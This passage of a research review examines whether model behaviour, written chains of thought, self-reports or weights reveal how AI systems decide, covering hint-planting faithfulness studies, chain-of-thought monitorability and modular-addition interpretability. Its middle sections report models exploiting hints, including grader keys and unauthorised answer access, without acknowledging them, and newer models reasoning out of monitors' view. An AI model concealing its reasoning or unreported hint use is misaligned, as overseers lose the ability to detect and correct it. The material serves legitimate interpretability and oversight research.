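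The ranking of criteria is not decisive either. The agents ranked the criteria before reading the site, and what they put first when asked may not be what drove their verdicts. Hoffman's method would have been useful here. He asked judges to divide 100 points among the cues by importance, then compared their answers with the weights that fitted their judgements. The two sometimes differed a good deal. Taken at face value, the rankings also count against the argument, because the people favoured style and the agents favoured a criterion that professional fact-checkers use. When both groups put factual accuracy first, Loru and colleagues attribute this to probable deliberation in people and to learned word associations in the models. Because the observation is the same in both cases, drawing opposite conclusions requires other evidence that distinguishes them.

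Their best evidence comes from giving the models only a site's web address. On F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, Gemini scored 0.78 with the address alone and 0.86 with the page, while GPT scored 0.77 and 0.79. The models evidently learned a good deal about outlets in training, and GPT gained almost nothing from the page. But using an outlet's reputation is different from reacting to words, and Quattrociocchi says reputation is one of the things people use. A model that can rate an outlet without the page may also still use the page when it is provided. A simple experiment would be to present one outlet's homepage under another outlet's name and see whether the rating matches the homepage or the name.

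The conclusion about lexical associations could still be right. The agreement figures and the political asymmetry hold either way, but they are compatible with several procedures, and the term "lexical associations" is too vague to tell which steps it rules out.

### When does a prediction become an explanation?

Language models are also used to explain human decisions. Researchers give a model a description of someone's situation, and it predicts the person's choice and writes a reason for it. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) argues that researchers often treat success at this task as if it explained the decision. Wang separates three claims, each of which needs more evidence than the one before.

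| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction: the model captures what people choose | Accurate predictions of new choices | Why people chose as they did |
| Rationale: the model gives a plausible reason | Readers or experts find the reason coherent and informative | Whether that reason had anything to do with the choice |
| Explanation: the model's account tracks what produced the choice | Tests aimed at a stated cause, which weaker accounts would fail | Other tasks, other people and other levels of description |

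Wang also allows credit for proposing a hypothesis, which falls short of explanation but may be what a scientist needs. He worries most about a system that predicts well and separately makes up plausible explanations. A language model told that the leader picked Ana can write that experience mattered most, but it might argue just as fluently for the reference if told that the leader picked Ben. Wang therefore suggests withholding or swapping the outcomes to see whether the explanations merely follow them.

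One of Wang's examples concerns gambles. A model may correctly predict that someone will refuse a bet and attribute the refusal to loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. A general dislike of risk would predict the same refusal. Changing the reference point, so that the same outcome counts as a gain instead of a loss, can help distinguish the two explanations. Wang also proposes testing explanations on artificial agents whose rule the researchers know. This is a good check, but the cases must be chosen carefully. If the agents were Procedures A and B with yes/no cues, an explainer that saw only their choices could do no better than guess which procedure produced them.

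Some researchers will answer that prediction is the main goal of science, or that a reason counts as an explanation if it helps someone understand or contest a decision. Wang accepts both aims as worthwhile and objects only to counting them as support for the third claim. Others point out that people's accounts of their own decisions are unreliable too, and he replies that this is why psychologists don't take such accounts on trust. The dispute is only partly about the word "explanation", because a formula that fits the old cases can fail on new kinds of case where knowing the procedure would have helped.

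Wang's argument is about human decisions, and he notes that even a true account of a language model's computation may not describe the person whose decisions the model predicts. The same three claims apply when the language model makes the decisions, and policy capturing supports the first.

### The case for watching behaviour

For many purposes, only the first claim matters. An applicant who gets a smaller loan because of her gender has a complaint whatever steps led to the decision, and Lerman and Dover could find that pattern in commercial models without access to the weights. Behavioural tests also cover the whole system that people use. In the news study, a verdict from the Gemini agents depended on several calls to the model, the instructions for each, and a tool that downloaded pages. An account of one pass through Gemini's weights would leave most of that out.

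Behaviour can also refute a proposed procedure if the proposal is precise enough to test. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tests a theory from economics about how people choose between a cheap product and a better, more expensive one. According to the theory, people first use the context to categorise the purchase as a treat or a practical matter, and the category then changes how much attention they give to quality and price. If a product's value is a<sub>Q</sub> × quality − a<sub>P</sub> × price, thinking of jam as a treat should raise a<sub>Q</sub> relative to a<sub>P</sub>.

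The researchers ran 140,000 trials on 12 models. The choices alone supported the theory. Every model chose the expensive product more often when the context suggested a treat, and the average model was more than twice as likely to choose it as in a practical context. The researchers then varied prices and quality slightly to estimate how sensitive ten of the models were to each. Under the theory, a treat context should make a model more sensitive to quality and less sensitive to price. Only 26% of the combinations of model and context showed both changes, about what one would expect if the direction of each were random. In 62%, only one of the two changed as predicted. The models consistently preferred lower prices and higher quality, so they were not choosing at random. Their choices also fitted the theory's first step, since context mattered most where the category was ambiguous.

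This is strong evidence against the second step as a general account of these models, although another language model scored the quality of each product. Sun and colleagues conclude that language models and people decide by different mechanisms, which follows only to the extent that the theory is right about people. Their results also do not show what the models do instead of shifting attention between price and quality.

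## Does a model's written reasoning describe its procedure?

When people's choices don't show which of two procedures they used, psychologists often ask them to describe what they are doing. In a think-aloud study, participants say their thoughts aloud as they work on a problem, and researchers transcribe the recordings and break them into steps. Psychologists call this process tracing, a term that also covers tracking eye movements and logging which facts people look up. If a team leader says "Ana has the experience, Ben doesn't, so Ana," that is evidence that the leader used Procedure A, which stops at the first difference.

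Psychologists have long disagreed about how far to trust people's explanations of their own judgements. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, described a study in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked about it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often cannot observe what causes their judgements, and name plausible causes instead.

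In *Protocol Analysis* (1993), Ericsson and Simon argued that people can accurately report what they are attending to at the time, and that doing so may slow them down but mostly leaves the steps unchanged. Asking for reasons is different, because it sends people looking for information they may never have used. This view is compatible with the shopper findings, since the shoppers were explaining a choice they had already made. They probably never thought about position, so a think-aloud recording would have missed it too.

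*Linear Regression and Process-Tracing Models of Judgment* (Einhorn, Kleinmuntz and Kleinmuntz, 1979) compares process tracing with the regression formulas of policy capturing. It argues that the two complement each other because they describe the same judgement at different levels of detail. For a leader who follows Procedure A, a recording can show the order in which the leader checks the cues and where the search stops, while regression gives the 4:2:1 weights that summarise many choices. But recordings can also leave out detail, since a remark like "The reference worries me, but she has the experience" shows which cues the leader compared but almost nothing about how.

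### Reading a chain of thought as a protocol

A language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, looks much like a think-aloud recording, and some researchers analyse it as one. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had GPT-5 and two models with public weights judge 1,200 moral scenarios, each in four written steps. Another language model then scored each step by dividing 100 points among five ethical theories, including utilitarianism and an ethics of duty. The top-scoring theory changed from one step to the next 55 to 58% of the time, and it stayed the same throughout in only 16 to 18% of responses.

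This process-level account of moral judgement contains information that the verdicts alone do not. But the most common score for a leading theory was only about 35 points, when an even split would give each theory 20, so a modest difference in scoring could be counted as a change of theory. The prompt also dictated the steps. All three models moved towards utilitarianism at the third step, where the prompt told them to consider several perspectives, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may have contributed.

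In a separate test on six OpenAI models, accuracy was 60.8% when the models reasoned in the four steps and could draw on any theory, 53.8% when they answered freely, and 53.4% when they had to use the four steps but keep to one theory. This suggests that the form of the written reasoning can affect the verdict, but it doesn't show that the model reached its verdict by the steps it wrote.

### Does the answer depend on the text?

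A model may need a written step to reach its answer, because later steps use it. Alternatively, the answer may already be settled when the model starts writing, in which case the text only rationalises it.

The first case arises because information in a standard language model moves forward through a fixed number of layers in each pass. A result from the last layer can get back to the first only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it on the next pass. A calculation with more successive steps than the layers can carry out therefore has to go through the text. Choosing between Ana and Ben takes far fewer steps. A single neuron can do it, so a model that writes "Ana 4, Ben 3, so Ana" may not have needed the totals.

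Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by changing that reasoning. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut short, inserted mistakes into or paraphrased the reasoning of Claude models and checked whether the answer changed. The effect varied substantially from task to task, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. In the applicants example, a researcher could change "Ben 3" to "Ben 5" and let the model continue. If the model now picks Ben, its choice depended on the written total. If it still picks Ana, the total may not have affected the choice, or the model may have corrected the mistake without writing the correction down.

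Even the clear result shows only that the model read two totals and picked the larger. The model produced the 4 and the 3 in earlier passes, and the text does not show how. A chain of thought that the answer depends on can therefore accurately describe the large steps while leaving out the small ones.

### Planting a hint

The best-known experiments test only whether the written reasoning mentions something that demonstrably changed the answer. Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. In one version, they gave a model several worked examples in which the correct option was always "A". The model became more likely to choose "A" on a new question, and then wrote an argument for that option without mentioning the pattern. Shoppers in the stockings study similarly explained their choices without mentioning the position that had influenced them.

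In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. According to Young, they found that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When they trained models in a setting that rewarded exploiting a hint, the models learned to exploit it but mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

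Young repeated the experiment on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question first without a hint, then with a hint that pointed to a randomly chosen wrong option, for example by attributing that option to a Stanford professor. Young counted a switch to the suggested option as influence. The five kinds of hint that consisted of added text produced 10,276 switches, in about a third of the runs. For each switch, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the written reasoning relied on the hint. A second method searched the reasoning for keywords and passed unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

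| Source of the suggested answer | Switches | Acknowledged (Claude Sonnet 4) | Acknowledged (keywords and panel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader's key | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answers | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

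Overall, Claude Sonnet 4 detected an acknowledgement in 69.7% of the switches, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. The number of parameters active on each token hardly predicted a model's rate. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost double the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. This explanation is reasonable, but it implies that neither number is a fixed property of DeepSeek-R1.

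The row for the professor's opinion shows how much the result depends on the standard for disclosure. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 judged that they relied on the professor in only about half the cases. A model might write "the professor says C, but let me check", and then give an argument that happens to end at C. Whether that counts as disclosure depends partly on the definition. There were no human labels to settle which judge was right.

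Some of the reasoning that left out the hint may also have been accurate, because the hint may not have caused the switch. A sixth kind of hint only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, which gives no information about the answer, yet the models switched to it in 186 of 5,976 runs. If they switched to the wrong option equally often in the other conditions, then up to 186 of the 650 switches in the first row were unrelated to the hint, and the true rate of acknowledgement could be as high as half.

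Young also compared the chain of thought with the final reply shown to the user. By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the replies did. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Someone who read only the replies would therefore miss most mentions of the hint. Young interprets the gap as models recognising the hint's influence and then suppressing it. But the prompt told them to select exactly one answer, so many replies may have left out the hint because they were short.

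Hint experiments can prove that a model's written reasoning is incomplete. If a hint changed the answer and the reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning has omitted a cause. When the reasoning does mention the hint, that is weaker evidence about the procedure. For example, if the hint is a professor's opinion, the reasoning can correctly identify it as an influence without showing how the model weighed it against its own working.

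### Asking for the weights

Another approach is to give a model known weights for making a choice and ask it to report them. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this in *Self-Interpretability* with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make, such as Macbeth choosing a condo. Every option had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute. A character always chose the option with the higher weighted sum.

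The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the attribute weights behind those choices. They then had each model make 50 new choices per character and fitted a regression to estimate the weights it was now using. These correlated 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended weights, so the training had worked. In separate conversations containing none of its choices, they asked each model to imagine making such a decision and report how heavily it was weighing each attribute.

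The reported weights correlated 0.54 with the fitted weights for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. The original models, without the training, had correlations of 0.10 and −0.01 on the same question. This comparison is the strongest part of the study. The models could not have guessed the weights from common sense, because the weights were random, or inferred them from their own choices, because none were in view. Evidently, the models had gained some information about the weights that they could report.

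Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report weights correctly for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. They also rose for 100 new characters whose preferences the models had to supply themselves, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. For comparison, the highest correlation found in people is about 0.80. Common sense is harder to rule out as an explanation for the results with the new characters, since a model's general idea of what a character such as Jean Valjean would want could guide both its choices and its report. Some of the improvement may also have come from learning how to use the scale.

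The paper's subtitle refers to "complex internal processes" that drive the models' decisions, which goes further than the evidence. The models' reports matched regression weights, which cannot distinguish a model that adds from one that stops at the first difference. A model that followed Procedure A and reported weights of 4, 2 and 1 would be scored as perfectly accurate, even though it never added anything. The question asked only for weights, so a model that stopped at the first difference had no opportunity to say so. A more revealing experiment would train one model to stop and another to add, using cases where the two rules conflict, and then ask each model which rule it follows.

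Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected, because the training that instilled the weights might also have taught the models to state them. A report could then be accurate without any connection to the computation behind a particular choice. Reports about steps can also be wrong, as when Claude said it had added two numbers by the method taught in school when it had computed the sum another way.

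### Newer models write less down

Since then, the leading models have become better at working without written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into the chain of thought. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for detecting what the model is doing than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

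In 2025, before the change, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that reading models' reasoning for signs of bad intent was promising, but warned that it might be fragile and urged developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. OpenAI's chief scientist was a co-author, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* when safety researchers raised the issue after Astra's release.

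OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces part of the change to the earliest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The researchers found that models with lower perplexity after this stage, meaning they predict text better, also reason better without a chain of thought. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. They also found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text from other models can make the chain of thought more controllable, meaning the model can better shape what it writes there. They rightly call both measures imperfect proxies, since a model that can reason without a chain of thought may still use one. Even so, they expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

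In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), the blogger draganover collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and asks all the leading companies to publish their figures. Draganover also mentions reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs activations through the same layers several times before producing a token. If so, Astra can take more successive steps before it has to write anything down.

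The main reply is that written reasoning remains informative when a model cannot do the task without it. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2025 that a chain of thought can be useful for monitoring even if it doesn't exactly mirror the computation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made a similar case that year in a post called *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*. The hint experiments are an unfavourable test because a model can easily use the information that a professor prefers C without writing it down. To plan a long cyberattack, however, a model has to keep track of many intermediate results, and the text is the obvious place to put them.

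This seems right for tasks that need written reasoning, and it explains why companies still monitor chains of thought they know are incomplete. But fewer tasks need written reasoning as models improve at working without it, and many of the judgements people most want explained never needed it. Choosing between two applicants or rating a news site takes few steps, so a model can often reach its answer before it writes anything.

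Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. This training improved monitoring in all three models tested whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case because earlier training had compressed it. In models with undamaged reasoning, it made unsafe responses easier to predict and the reasoning more relevant to the final answer. These improvements may be enough for monitoring, but they have an obvious weakness as evidence about procedure. A chain of thought that merely announced the coming answer would also be highly informative about the output, without containing any of the steps that led to it.

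## Has a procedure ever been read from the weights of a small network?

Researchers have read procedures from the weights of several small networks. The most studied of these do modular addition, which is how people add hours on a clock. This task makes a good test case because researchers can check a network on every possible input, change any weight and run it again, and compare a proposed procedure with others that give the same answers. They have been running such tests since 2023 and still disagree about how many procedures these networks learn.

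### Addition on a clock face

Six hours after 8 o'clock it is 2 o'clock, because a clock starts again after 12. Mathematicians call this modular addition and write it as 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12). Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a network to do it with 113 in place of 12. The network was a transformer, the design behind language models, with only one layer. A table of weights called the embedding gives each number from 0 to 112 its own list of 128 values. Attention combines the lists for the two numbers being added, 512 neurons process the result, and the network gives each of the 113 possible answers a score.

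The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those pairs but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 rounds of training, it abruptly began to get nearly all the unseen pairs right, which researchers call grokking. It could not have been looking up the unseen pairs in a memorised table, but its answers did not reveal which procedure it was using, since every correct procedure for modular addition gives the same answers.

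Nanda and colleagues worked out a procedure from the weights. It is now usually called the Clock algorithm, and it replaces adding with rotating:

1. Choose a frequency k, set w = 2πk/113, and represent each number a by the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle.
2. Combine the points for a and b into the point for their sum, using two identities from school trigonometry: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
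3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). The score is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer.
4. Do this for a few different frequencies, add up the scores, and choose the answer with the highest total.

On an ordinary clock, with 12 in place of 113 and k = 1, each hour is 30°. To add 8 and 6, 8 becomes 240°, with cosine −0.5 and sine −0.87, and 6 becomes 180°, with cosine −1 and sine 0. The identities give the sum a cosine of (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5 and a sine of (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87, which is the point at 60°, or 2 o'clock. The answer 2 scores 1, while 3, which is 30° away, scores 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

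The wrong answer 3 scores close to the right answer, 2, and with 113 numbers on the circle the nearest wrong answers would score more than 0.998. The procedure therefore needs several frequencies to separate them. Suppose the 12-hour network adds a second circle with k = 5, on which each hour is 150°. The answer 3 scores −0.87 there, so its total falls to 0, while 2 scores 1 again, for a total of 2. The best wrong answers are now 0 and 4, with totals of 1. Numbers that are close together on one circle can be far apart on another, and only the right answer gets the top score on every circle.

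### What the weights contained

In a talk called *Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nanda recalled that the first hint was that the embedding table was full of circles. A Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies, showed that the table contained sizeable amounts of only six of the 56 possible frequencies, unlike an untrained table. The later parts of the network used five of those six: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

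That finding concerns only how the network represents numbers. The weights between the neurons and the answers gave better evidence about the procedure. If the network computes its scores as in step 3, the weights leading to answer c should vary with c as cos(wc) and sin(wc), for the five frequencies and no others. These ten patterns reproduced the whole 113-by-512 table of weights with an error of less than 0.55% of its size.

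The same weights also specify where the results of step 2 should be, because each pattern reads one particular combination of neurons. Nanda and colleagues computed these ten combinations for every pair of numbers. The predicted function, cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)), accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in each combination. This is much more convincing than a successful probe, because the network's own output weights determined which combinations to look at.

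Most individual neurons also fitted the account. For 433 of the 512, a simple formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85% of the neuron's activity. The neurons for a given frequency affected the scores only through that frequency.

The researchers then tested the account by ablation, measuring how each change affected the loss, the error that training minimizes. The intact network's loss was 2.4 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised it by only 3%. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised it considerably, but removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten combinations that the output weights read raised the loss to 5.27, which is higher than the 4.73 expected from guessing at random among 113 answers.

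Removing some parts of the network improves it, probably because those parts were left over from the memorising stage. Nanda and colleagues supported this by applying their tests to copies of the network saved during training. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 rounds, performance on unseen pairs hardly changed, but removing the five frequencies increasingly hurt performance on the training pairs, so the network was already coming to depend on those frequencies. Performance on unseen pairs improved abruptly afterwards, as weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, removed the memorised answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes grokking as the controlled setting in which this way of tracking a mechanism has been shown most completely.

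This is strong evidence that the network adds by means of circles. It is weaker evidence for the particular steps, because the ablations tested the Clock against memorisation and not against another procedure that uses the same circles. Removing a frequency would damage both the Clock and that other procedure. Deleting the experience cue has the same problem, since it can't distinguish a leader who stops at the first difference from one who adds up points.

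### Pizza

Within months, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported a rival procedure. The team trained two networks to add modulo 59: an ordinary transformer like Nanda's, and one whose attention was fixed to give both numbers equal weight. Step 2 of the Clock has to multiply values from a by values from b. Ordinary attention can help with this, but fixed attention cannot. The network with fixed attention still learned to add perfectly, and its embedding also arranged the numbers in circles.

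Zhong and colleagues worked out that it starts by averaging the two points. The average of two points on a circle lies inside the circle, and some more trigonometry shows where:

average = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The part in brackets is a direction that depends only on the sum, and the factor in front, which depends only on the difference, sets how far the point is from the centre. On the 12-hour clock, 8 and 6 are at 240° and 180°, so their average lies at 210°, 0.87 from the centre. The average of 1 and 1 lies at 30°, at the other end of the same line through the centre. The average of every pair that adds up to 2 on the clock falls on this line. The regions closest to each such line look like pairs of opposite pizza slices, which gave the algorithm its name.

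The direction corresponds to half the sum, so the network still has to double the angle. Doubling either 30° or 210° gives 60°, or 2 o'clock. Neurons can approximate this doubling with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for any angle t. Two ordinary neurons can compute an absolute value. For 8 and 6, the simplest version of the method gives the coordinates 0.32 and 0.61. Their direction is about 63°, and the nearest hour is 2.

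Doubling the angle leaves the distance from the centre as it was, so it stays in the final score. The Clock's score for answer c is cos(w(a+b−c)), while the Pizza's is roughly |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)). These are the resulting scores for some pairs whose correct answer is 2, using one circle:

| Pair | Hours apart | Clock's score for 2 | Pizza's score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
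| 8 + 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 5 + 9 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 + 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The last row shows the Pizza's weak point. The numbers 4 and 10 are opposite each other on the clock, so they average to its centre. So do 1 and 7, although the answers are 2 and 8. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs nearly are. The network handles this by using several circles, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are not on another.

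Zhong and colleagues confirmed this by reducing the embeddings to one or three circles. With one circle, the network with fixed attention got 32.8% of all pairs right, failing completely at certain differences between a and b. With three circles it got 91.4%. The ordinary transformer got 100% with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on the difference even with one.

They also quantified the contrast with a measure called distance irrelevance. It is how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference, divided by how much it varies over all pairs. In a Pizza network, the difference largely determines the score, so the ratio is near 0. In a Clock network, any variation in the score is unrelated to the difference, so the ratio is near 1. The ratio was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the ordinary one.

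A second measure, gradient symmetry, compares how the scores change when the first number's embedding is changed slightly with how they change when the second's is. The effects should match in a Pizza network, since it uses only the average of the two embeddings. Gradient symmetry was 99% for the network with fixed attention and 33% for the ordinary one.

Zhong and colleagues then mixed fixed and ordinary attention in varying proportions. Single-layer networks of a given width learned the Pizza when the share of ordinary attention was low and the Clock when it was high, with a sharp boundary between them. In wider networks, the Clock required a higher share of ordinary attention. Their explanation is that extra width improves the layers of neurons more than it improves attention, so training relies more on the absolute values that neurons can compute. Some networks seemed to combine the two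 procedures, using some circles for the Clock and others for the Pizza.

Most of the networks they trained fitted neither description. Only 34% of the fully accurate single-layer networks had circular embeddings, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left the study of their procedures for later work. So even for a task this simple, knowing about the Clock and the Pizza isn't enough to predict which procedure another network will use.

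### One algorithm or two?

In 2025 a different group argued, in two papers, that the Clock and the Pizza are less different than they look. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) compare both to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, an ancient result about recovering a number from its remainders. To find 8 + 6 (mod 12), one can work modulo 3 and modulo 4 separately. Modulo 3 the numbers are 2 and 0, which sum to 2. Modulo 4 they are 0 and 2, which also sum to 2. The answer is therefore 2, the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by either 3 or 4.

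The Chinese remainder theorem needs a modulus that splits into factors, but 59 and 113 are prime. McCracken and colleagues argue that the networks follow an approximate version that works for any modulus. A neuron tuned to one frequency is active only when the answer lies in a certain stretch of that frequency's circle. This narrows down the possible answers, much as knowing the remainder modulo 3 does. Each additional frequency rules out different answers, and the correct answer is where all the stretches overlap.

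McCracken and colleagues used this idea to prove that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. When they trained networks on prime and composite moduli of very different sizes, the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve, as predicted. With a modulus of 66, the networks tended to choose frequencies that matched its factors. The Clock and the Pizza both fit the scheme. The paper compares them to two programs that explore a road network outwards from a starting point, one storing its to-do list as a linked list and the other as a queue.

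*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* also lists open questions. Single-layer networks without a trainable embedding learn about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, and adding an embedding or another layer reduces this to a handful. The researchers can't explain the change, and they ask whether the network learns something important that they and everyone before them have missed.

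In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that there are two circuits. They observe that nearly every neuron in the first layer after attention receives a wave in a plus a wave in b of the same frequency. If the two waves are aligned in every neuron, the neurons together carry only the sum of the two points on the circle, which is the Pizza's disc. If the waves are independently offset, the neurons carry all four coordinates of the two points, which form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the coordinates in pairs flattens the torus into the disc. The neurons do not receive the Clock's combined point, (cos w(a+b), sin w(a+b)), in either case, so the researchers conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

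They checked this on hundreds of trained networks and on the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues released. Both released networks showed the same disc, with over 99% of the variation in two dimensions. The ordinary transformer was apparently doing something close to the Pizza's averaging in the layer where it was supposed to differ. They also found that neither distance irrelevance nor gradient symmetry always separates networks with ordinary attention from those with fixed attention.

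This is a serious objection to the original account, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still found a strong difference in gradient symmetry between the two designs. They also found that a few neurons in networks with ordinary attention receive a term that mixes a and b, and they describe attention there as a weak extra source of non-linearity. The multiplication by attention that the Clock depends on seems to be present, but to contribute much less to the computation than people had thought.

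In the latest work on telling the two apart, *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) built artificial tables of perfect Clock scores and perfect Pizza scores, and fitted each with the other's formula. Either formula explained 81% of the variation in the other's table (the exact share is 8/π²). This is because the Pizza's score is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor depends on the difference but averages about 0.64, so a large part of the Pizza pattern is a weaker Clock pattern. Someone who tested only the Clock formula on a Pizza network could therefore get a good fit and wrongly conclude that the network used the Clock.

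By this standard, the scores of Nanda and colleagues' original network still look like a Clock's. A sum of five Clock terms explained 95% of the variation in those scores, more than it could explain in a pure Pizza network.

Sager and colleagues used two better tests on their own networks, which added modulo 31. First, they fitted the Clock terms and then added the Pizza terms, which improved the fit by at most 0.0012, compared with 0.19 for the artificial Pizza table. The second test, distance irrelevance, gave values between 0.976 and 0.990. These results rule out the Pizza but don't quite establish the Clock's middle step, because the networks received the two numbers side by side. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues had found that such networks build the torus and also have high distance irrelevance.

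In Sager and colleagues' standard networks, the Clock terms explained only 57% of the variation in the scores, yet the fitted formula alone gave the right answer for every pair held out of training. The formula evidently captures what determines the answer but leaves much of the network's computation unexplained.

### When are two procedures the same?

The people in this dispute agree on most of the measurements but disagree about how much two networks may differ and still count as running the same algorithm. As Pylyshyn argued about calculators, whether two systems take the same steps depends on what counts as a step.

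If two networks count as the same whenever they give the same answers, there is nothing to discover inside them. Some of the unifying claims come close to this standard. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe all their networks as computing one map, from the torus of input pairs to the circle of answers, through different intermediate stages. But that map is modular addition expressed in angles, so any correct network that starts from circles will compute it, and networks that do so through different intermediate stages follow different procedures.

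The approximate remainder scheme is a more substantial claim because it rules out both a memorised table and a procedure that adds the numbers, then subtracts 113 if the total is too large. It also made a falsifiable prediction about how many frequencies the networks would use. At that level of detail, the Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm.

At a finer level of description, the Clock and the Pizza are two different algorithms. Someone who knew that a network was a Pizza could predict which pairs of inputs it would get wrong after a researcher removed all the circles but one, while someone who knew only that it used approximate remainders could not. Sager and colleagues further distinguish the algorithm from the circuit, meaning how the algorithm is spread over neurons. By changing how training distributes its corrections among neurons, they obtained the same algorithm in circuits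 of effectively about 154 or 254 neurons out of 256. The larger circuits better tolerated the loss of random neurons, while the smaller ones adapted about twice as fast to subtraction.

None of these grains is the only correct one, so a reasonable rule is to choose the coarsest description that still predicts the network's behavior under the interventions and on the new inputs one cares about, and to say which description that is. For example, "This network uses the Clock" may be true of the scores but false of the first layer of neurons. Likewise, somebody who only wants to know whether the team leader stops early can treat adding up each applicant's points and adding up the differences as the same procedure, but somebody who plans to alter Ben's total needs to distinguish them. Some researchers have exhaustively counted the rival explanations that fit very small networks, and such counts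 also depend on the choice of grain.

Whether a procedure is visible can depend on the choice of description. Earlier studies of networks that multiply modulo a prime had found no small set of frequencies, which suggested that multiplication used a messier algorithm. In *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), Nguyen trained a network like Nanda's to multiply modulo 113. With the numbers in their usual order, none of the 512 neurons was tuned to a single frequency. When Nguyen reordered the numbers by their discrete logarithm (the power of 3 that equals the number modulo 113), 496 of the neurons were tuned to a single frequency, and four frequencies stood out in the embedding. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the network could multiply by running the Clock on the logarithms.

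The order of the 112 numbers comes from the mathematics of multiplication, not from the network, so Nguyen could not adjust it until the result looked good. Without that constraint, reordering so many numbers would give an analyst enough freedom to deserve the same suspicion as Putnam's labels for the rock. The mechanism appeared in about 80% of the training runs with different random starting points. The network's embedding places each number at the right angle from the start, so the network does not calculate logarithms. After that step, a network that multiplies can follow the same procedure as one that adds, even though they compute different functions.

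### A network that plans its moves

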